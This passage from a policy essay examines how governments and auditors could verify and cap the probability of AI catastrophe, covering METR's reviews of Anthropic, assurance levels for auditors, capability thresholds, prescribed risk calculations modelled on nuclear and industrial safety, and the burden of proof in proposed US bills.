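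Having a second team make the same estimate could show how much the result depends on who made it. METR's figure is only a partial test of Anthropic's, since both come from the company's data. Access to those data made a difference, however. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed. A fair replication would give both teams the unreleased models' scores. For a probability of catastrophe, each team would also draw up its own pathways and choose its own experts.

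### The verdict an auditor could sign

Anthropic gave its August risk ratings in words rather than numbers. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' or users' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR also used words in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The first of these exchanges, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), discussed a rating of "very low but not negligible".

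None of these ratings is a numerical probability of catastrophe (METR's 1.9 is a rate of progress), so a regulator could not compare them with a cap. A company and its auditor can both rate a risk "low" even if one means one in 1,000 a year and the other means one in a million.

If a company published a risk estimate, an auditor could honestly sign a conditional statement about it. The auditor might certify that the reported facts agree with the company's records, that the tests ran as described, and that a search for pathways missing from the estimate found no serious ones. The statement could add that the company followed a stated procedure with its experts, and that the estimate ranges from, say, 2×10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁴ a year under the assumptions the auditor tried. A regulator with a cap of 10⁻³ could accept this. If the cap were 10⁻⁵, which falls inside that range, the law would need a rule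 for deciding whether the company complies. The auditor could not honestly certify that the true probability is below either cap.

The statement would also need an expiry date. METR published its verdict on the July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it applied to. At twice the earlier pace, AI progresses as much in 16 weeks as it used to in 32. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds.

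### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state how far readers can trust a finding, and define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this. The auditor needs more access at each higher level. Depending on the audit's scope, this can include access to the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company uses its chips, governance records and interviews with staff.

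| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information the company provides, and mainly covers a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across all relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
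| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A probability cap would probably need audits at AAL-4, the highest level. A company that could lose its main product over an estimate has a strong reason to hide unfavourable evidence, and only an AAL-4 auditor could rule that out. The auditor would also have to establish that the company had no undisclosed model, which would require knowing what all its chips were doing. Inspectors enforcing a ban on large training runs face the same problem.

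The paper has authors at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that stand to gain work and influence if auditing spreads. Dean Ball, who opposed Tegmark in the debate over a ban, is also an author, though Brundage and colleagues stress that an author need not endorse every claim.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. In the proposal, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Amodei cites bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. According to Chan and Huamani, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported the idea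 of independent evaluators with such access.

Anthropic began working with a team from METR the following month, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require some redactions. It is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, on narrower terms.

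METR had less freedom under its earlier arrangements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, although it made no redactions.

For the November assessment of research speed, Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with about 15 employees over 11 weeks. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. METR kept control of its conclusions, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it could help other developers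 go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's concern about leaks is reasonable, since an auditor who holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believed no sensitive information was lost. But a regulator could see the evidence without making it public. Brundage and colleagues propose giving unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the evidence.

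### A threshold that counts expectations

One rule in Anthropic's policy depends partly on a prediction. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Based on METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it.

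Counting expectations makes the threshold more cautious, because the company need not wait until a measurement is beyond dispute, which could take a long time given METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9. It also makes the threshold harder to audit, because to check a company's claim that it has not crossed the threshold, an auditor would have to establish what its leaders privately expected. The auditor can read the company's forecasts, as METR did for one future model, and later compare them with the results. A claim that the company has crossed the threshold is less suspect, because the company has little reason to exaggerate the danger unless it wants to impress investors.

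### Who pays and who chooses

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it reviews, though it acknowledges that they have given it access and free use of their models. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments. A company that disliked a review could therefore cut off METR's access but not its income.

Gyges argues that METR is no real check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it has. METR's unfavourable findings in May and November are evidence that these ties have not silenced it, but the objection about authority remains because METR could not make Anthropic act on either finding.

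Anthropic also chose its reviewer. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, can request an outside review of the risk report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust did not request one in August.

The choice of auditor would matter much more under a cap than under a ban. Suppose that a system's true risk is three times the limit, and that 90 per cent of honest auditors' estimates fall within a factor of ten of the truth in either direction. A randomly chosen honest auditor has about a 22 per cent chance of putting the system below the limit. If the company can consult five such auditors independently and publish the result it prefers, the chance that at least one estimate falls below the limit is 70 per cent.

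Companies can get the same advantage from their assumptions. For example, an estimate of 3×10⁻⁵ a year might involve five debatable choices, each of which can halve the result. A company that makes all five in its own favour arrives at 9×10⁻⁷, just below a cap of one in a million. An auditor who examined the choices one at a time might find each one defensible. A regulator could make this harder by fixing the method before anyone knows the result, and by requiring companies to publish the estimate under the unfavourable choices too.

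Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, work on standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Brundage and colleagues also call for paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they review. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, could withdraw a firm's accreditation.

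Anthropic's openness so far is not a good guide to how companies would behave under a cap. It let METR in voluntarily, and no licence depended on the result. Anthropic admitted in the private report that the speed-up might exceed two, but the admission had little consequence for the company. If a figure above two had meant switching off its best model, Anthropic might have worded the report more guardedly.

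### Whether AI auditing could mature as nuclear review did

Nuclear reviewers have worked under better conditions than AI evaluators, who depend on a company's permission. The NRC, not a power company, appointed Lewis and his colleagues to review the 1975 study. It can also refuse a licence and check an operator's figures against its own risk models. AI evaluators also have less to measure a risk model against because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, most AI risk management standards were written for systems with narrow uses.

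But nuclear review also began with a study that outsiders could barely check. The published standards and the NRC's independent models came later. AI evaluators have progressed quickly by comparison. METR went from reviewing a company's written argument in October 2025 to examining the scores of the company's unreleased models less than a year later. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could create demand for audits through their purchasing rules, and that companies could start trials of AAL-3 methods now.

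AI auditors can repeat a test of a model thousands of times, whereas a nuclear analyst may wait years for a second failure of the same pump. With enough access, AI auditors might therefore verify the measured inputs to a risk estimate better than nuclear reviewers can. They still could not establish that the total probability of catastrophe is very small, and nuclear reviewers have never done so for their own estimates either.

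They may also have much less time. Nuclear regulators took more than twenty years to go from the first reactor study to routinely using PRA when deciding on changes to existing plants. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further within the next year.

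## Rules that join observable conditions to risk estimates

Nobody can certify that the total probability of an AI catastrophe is very small, but an inspector can repeat a test, check the inputs to a formula or ask to see a licence. Legislators can write a rule that requires nothing harder of the inspector. Someone else estimates the risk beforehand and derives from it a condition that an inspector can observe. The inspector may then check that condition perfectly even though the estimate is wrong.

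### Testing for an ability instead of a risk

Nuclear regulators limit core damage frequency as a surrogate for the risk to a plant's neighbours. Koessler and colleagues propose something similar for AI. A government or company decides how much risk it will accept, for example how far an AI system may raise the annual probability of a catastrophic biological attack. Analysts then map the routes from a model's abilities to that harm and work out the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit, which becomes the capability threshold.

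The invented figures of the earlier pandemic example show the arithmetic. Let p be the chance that a group obtains a workable design with the model's help. With two attempts a year, a 2 per cent chance of release and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, as before, the annual probability is

2 × p × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.002p.

A limit of 10⁻⁴ therefore allows p to reach 5 per cent. Suppose experts judge that p reaches 5 per cent when a model solves 60 per cent of a set of biology problems. An inspector then only has to give the model the problems and count the correct answers.

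The weak point is the conversion from risk to score. If a group with a design really has a 6 per cent chance of releasing the pathogen, a model that scores 60 per cent carries three times the permitted risk, and the inspector cannot tell. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends margins of safety to allow for such errors, and notes that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. To allow for a threefold error here, the experts would have to find the score at which p is only 1.7 per cent.

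A test score is easier to check than a core damage frequency, which has to be calculated. But most accidents that could kill people living near a reactor involve core damage, so a limit on its frequency covers most of the danger. A threshold on a biology test score, by contrast, does not cover cyber attacks or an AI system that escapes control. Each route to catastrophe needs its own threshold, so routes that nobody has thought of will not be covered.

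Companies can set capability thresholds without a risk target, and in 2024 they mostly did. Koessler and colleagues found that companies asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. Thresholds set this way can be too strict or inconsistent, allowing a much higher risk from hacking than from biology, for example. A common risk target would fix the inconsistency. Setting the target in advance would also make it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide it is acceptable.

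Even so, they want companies to consider risk targets when setting capability thresholds without being bound by those targets. A company might learn that one of its thresholds allows too much risk and keep it anyway, because the capability is very useful or because it has good reasons to distrust the risk estimate. This is sensible advice for a careful company, but it is difficult to enforce because an inspector can establish whether a model crossed a threshold, but not whether the company had a good reason for leaving the threshold where it was.

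Somebody also has to choose the target. Most regulators appear to have copied theirs from other industries or countries, whose targets differ widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of 10⁻⁶ a year for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of 10⁻¹¹ a year for fixed installations and tunnels.

For dangers that exist without AI, caps would usually limit the increase in risk that a model causes, but it is unclear what baseline to use. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁵ and regulators compare each model with the one before it. Ten models in a row could each add 9×10⁻⁶ and comply, but together they would raise the risk by 9×10⁻⁵.

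Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only as a first filter, because compute is an even poorer proxy for risk than capability. But a developer can forecast how much compute a model will use before training begins, when there is no model to test. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in this way, and a US executive order, since rescinded, used 10²⁶. A developer that crosses the threshold has to test and report, but may continue. The threshold has to be well below the level at which experts expect danger, because a dangerous model below it may escape testing altogether, while a harmless model above it only creates some unnecessary work for its developer.

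The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, relies mainly on capability thresholds. Its second draft, which Raman and colleagues quote, asked developers to say when they would stop because their safeguards could not keep risk "below an unacceptable level". In the final version, published in July 2025, each company defines measurable capability tiers for each risk and explains which it considers acceptable. It must include a safety margin and may also use risk estimates. An EU official can check a company against its own criteria, but another company might put the same model in a different tier.

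*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, would give federal agencies six months to publish a scale of hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards each level requires. Federal examiners stationed inside the leading companies would then test whether each model's safeguards matched its level.

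The framework is modeled partly on the US Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories, which depend mainly on how much radioactive material a facility holds. An inspector can measure that amount. AI has no equivalent quantity, so the agencies would probably have to rely on capability tests, and an examiner's verdict could be no more reliable than those tests.

Neither the EU Code nor the November framework contains a numerical probability. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators in other industries very rarely set risk limits in words alone. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) puts defining the harms and acceptable risks first in its list of gaps in AI regulation.

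### Prescribing the calculation

A government that wants a numerical risk estimate can prescribe how to calculate it. In the Netherlands, a company that handles large amounts of dangerous substances must calculate the annual risk of death from an accident there for someone who stayed permanently at a given point near its site. The limit for homes is one in a million. Dutch rules specify the program, Safeti-NL, and a manual with standard failure frequencies for tanks, pipes and other equipment.

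The manual's frequency for a pressurised tank that releases its contents all at once is 5×10⁻⁷ a year, and it gives the same figure for a tank that empties within ten minutes. Suppose that either accident has a 40 per cent chance of killing someone at the nearest house. Ignoring smaller leaks, each tank adds

(5×10⁻⁷ + 5×10⁻⁷) × 0.4 = 4×10⁻⁷ a year.

Two tanks comply with the limit, and a third would exceed it. The inspector has to confirm the number of tanks, their contents and their distance from the house, but doesn't have to estimate how often tanks burst.

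American regulators limit the expected number of casualties per rocket launch. According to Koessler and colleagues, they used to allow 30×10⁻⁶ each from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast, but in 2016 they replaced these limits with a single limit of 100×10⁻⁶ for all three together. A launch with 40×10⁻⁶ from debris and 5×10⁻⁶ from each of the others would have failed under the old rule, but its total of 50×10⁻⁶ is half the new limit. An AI law would likewise have to state whether its cap applied to the risk from each scenario or to the total.

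In simplified form, an operator multiplies the chance that the rocket breaks up by the number of people its debris would hit. If the chance is 5 per cent, the ground below has one inhabitant per square kilometre, and the debris would hit anyone within a total of 1,000 square metres (0.001 square kilometres), the result is

0.05 × 1 × 0.001 = 5×10⁻⁵.

An inspector can check the population against a census and the failure rate against earlier flights. The operator of a new rocket must take account of earlier rockets developed in similar circumstances. American operators can choose their method more freely than Dutch companies can, so the American regulator has more to review.

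The permitted probability of catastrophe also depends on which quantity the law limits. If a law capped average casualties from AI at 10⁻⁴ a year, the permitted probability of killing all eight billion people would be about 10⁻¹⁴, nearly a million times lower than the looser of Russell's two figures.

For AI, a government could publish a list of scenarios, a standard number of attackers for each, and an official curve for converting test scores into probabilities. In the pandemic example, the developer would supply only the model's score. Every competent auditor would then calculate the same probability, so the developer could no longer lower it by choosing a lenient auditor or adjusting debatable assumptions.

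But an official method can be wrong, and then a developer can comply with it while the real risk is far above the cap. The Dutch authorities could at least discover a large mistake. If the country had 10,000 of these tanks, the manual's figures would imply that one tank a century would empty suddenly or within ten minutes. If tanks actually failed ten times as often, this would happen about every ten years, and someone would eventually revise the manual. No government can correct an estimate of extinction risk by counting extinctions. The curve would also need revising for almost every generation of models, and in the meantime developers would learn which scores produced low risk estimates.

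A prescribed method also gives a developer little reason to look for routes to catastrophe that are missing from the official list, because the calculation ignores them. A law of this kind would therefore need to impose a duty to report any such routes that are found, and to let the regulator stop a model that had passed.

Koessler and colleagues suggest a looser version in which the government prescribes the procedure but leaves the figures to assessors. For the risk of a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it. An inspector could check who the assessors were and whether they worked separately. Assessors working separately could not adjust their answers to produce a convenient overall estimate, but they could all err in the same direction. If five assessors each gave a probability 30 per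 cent too low, the product of their estimates would be about a sixth of what it should be (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

### Bans that end when a condition is met

A government can also forbid an activity until a stated condition is met. In the meantime, inspectors enforce an ordinary conduct ban, and the question of risk comes up only when someone asks to lift the ban.

The Statement on Superintelligence has this form, since its prohibition would last until the public supports development and scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably". Pollsters can measure public support, and a government could test for scientific consensus, for example by requiring that 90 of 100 scientists on a panel consider a proposed development safe. An inspector could count the votes, but the scientists would have the same trouble judging safety as anyone asked to apply a probability cap.

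More than a third of surveyed AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more, so the condition is clearly unmet and the ban would hold. The condition would be much harder to apply if opinion moved. A government that wanted to lift the ban could appoint a more optimistic panel, and even an honestly chosen panel could be wrong. The wording "will be done" also means that scientists must predict how developers will behave. They might agree that a design was safe in careful hands and still doubt that every developer would be careful.

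The evidence might also arrive slowly. Scientists could study theory and weaker systems during a ban, but they could not test a superintelligence until someone was allowed to build one. Supporters would probably see this as a reason for the ban.

The Sanders–Casar bill avoids the problem for superintelligence by making the prohibition permanent. Its pause on other advanced systems would end once a new federal department had issued safety rules. Anyone can check whether the rules have been issued, but issuing them is evidence of safety only if they are good, and a department under industry pressure could issue weak rules to end the pause.

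### Who has to prove what

After the pause, the bill would require federal approval before a developer could deploy an advanced system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, and describes it as in effect a formal version of the Trump administration's current practice. Under such a law, officials judge the risk, and an inspector elsewhere only has to check that the developer has approval and released the model they approved.

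A licence also makes violations easier to punish. Cappelletti reports that the Sanders–Casar bill provides for up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and an American prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. A prosecutor could fairly easily prove that a company deployed a system without permission, but would find it very hard to prove that the system was capable of destroying humanity.

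Whoever bears the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and evidence about AI risk usually will be. Suppose the auditor's earlier range of 2×10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁴ a year is a 90 per cent interval of a lognormal distribution, and the cap is 10⁻⁵. The central estimate is then 2.4×10⁻⁵, and there is a 72 per cent chance that the true risk is above the cap. Neither the developer trying to prove compliance nor the regulator trying to prove a breach could do so with 95 per cent confidence.

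If the relative uncertainty stayed the same, the whole range would have to be 30 times lower for the developer to prove its case, or five times higher for the regulator to prove its case. For central estimates between about 8×10⁻⁷ and 1.2×10⁻⁴, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. This interval spans a factor of 150, the same as the uncertainty range, so better evidence would narrow it. Placing the burden on the developer, which knows most about the model, gives it a reason to look for that evidence. Raman and colleagues call this an affirmative safety approach.

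A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would require the government to justify stopping a model's release. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the draft, based on a copy Politico obtained. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess leading developers and their models. If they found a serious danger, they would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department would then have to present the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

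The government could block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyber attack or an escape from its developer's control. As reported, this trigger specifies the size of the harm but no numerical probability. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 billion in damage could cause it, and so could a model with a one-in-ten chance, although the average loss is $1,000 for the first and $100 million for the second. The government might block almost any capable model if "could" includes very small chances, but the trigger would almost never apply if the harm had to be likely. TechSpot notes that the wording resembles California's AI laws. One of them, SB 53, requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", which narrows the meaning but still leaves a court to decide how probable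 the harm must be.

An inspector could check most of the procedure in Anthropic's draft, including whether an evaluator was registered and whether a report arrived within 72 hours. The developer could pay the evaluator as long as the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence, but it would be harder for an inspector to establish that independence.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on outside verifiers licensed by the government. The July version would require each of the largest developers to retain one, according to *Frontier Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The verifier would continuously assess whether the developer's safeguards and governance achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Two verifiers could agree on every fact about the same safeguards and still disagree about whether the level of mitigation was acceptable.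 Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three serious bills on frontier AI now before Congress, all of which would let the government block dangerous models.

| Instrument | Who decides | If the risk remains unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, before release | No release without approval |
| Sanders–Casar bill, after the pause | The federal government, before deployment | No deployment without approval |
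| Anthropic's draft | A judge, on the government's evidence | The release can go ahead |
| EU Code of Practice | The company, by its own criteria | Depends on the criteria and safety margin |

Even under a licensing law, officials could approve a model because nobody had shown that it was dangerous, which would shift the burden of proof back to critics. To prevent this, the law would have to tell officials to refuse approval whenever the developer had not shown that its model was safe enough. Officials would also have to judge whether the developer's argument was convincing. Koessler and colleagues suggest requiring a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. But they warn that regulators may also have to make their own risk estimates.

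Koessler and colleagues describe milder responses to an uncertain estimate than refusal, such as another round of tests by outsiders or a duty to notify the regulator, who could then veto the release. A regulator could also set two limits, as British nuclear regulators do, and require extra precautions when an estimate falls between them. An inspector can easily confirm that a developer carried out the extra tests. But if the tests don't narrow the range of estimates, someone still has to decide whether the developer may proceed.

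If developers bear the burden of proof, the cap determines how many safe systems regulators reject. At 10⁻³ a year, a developer with the range above would get permission. At Russell's 10⁻⁸, the same developer would have to show that its safety argument almost certainly had no serious flaw, which probably no developer could do today. A cap that strict would amount to a ban on every system it covered, and inspectors would enforce it by looking for unlicensed models and the chips that train them.
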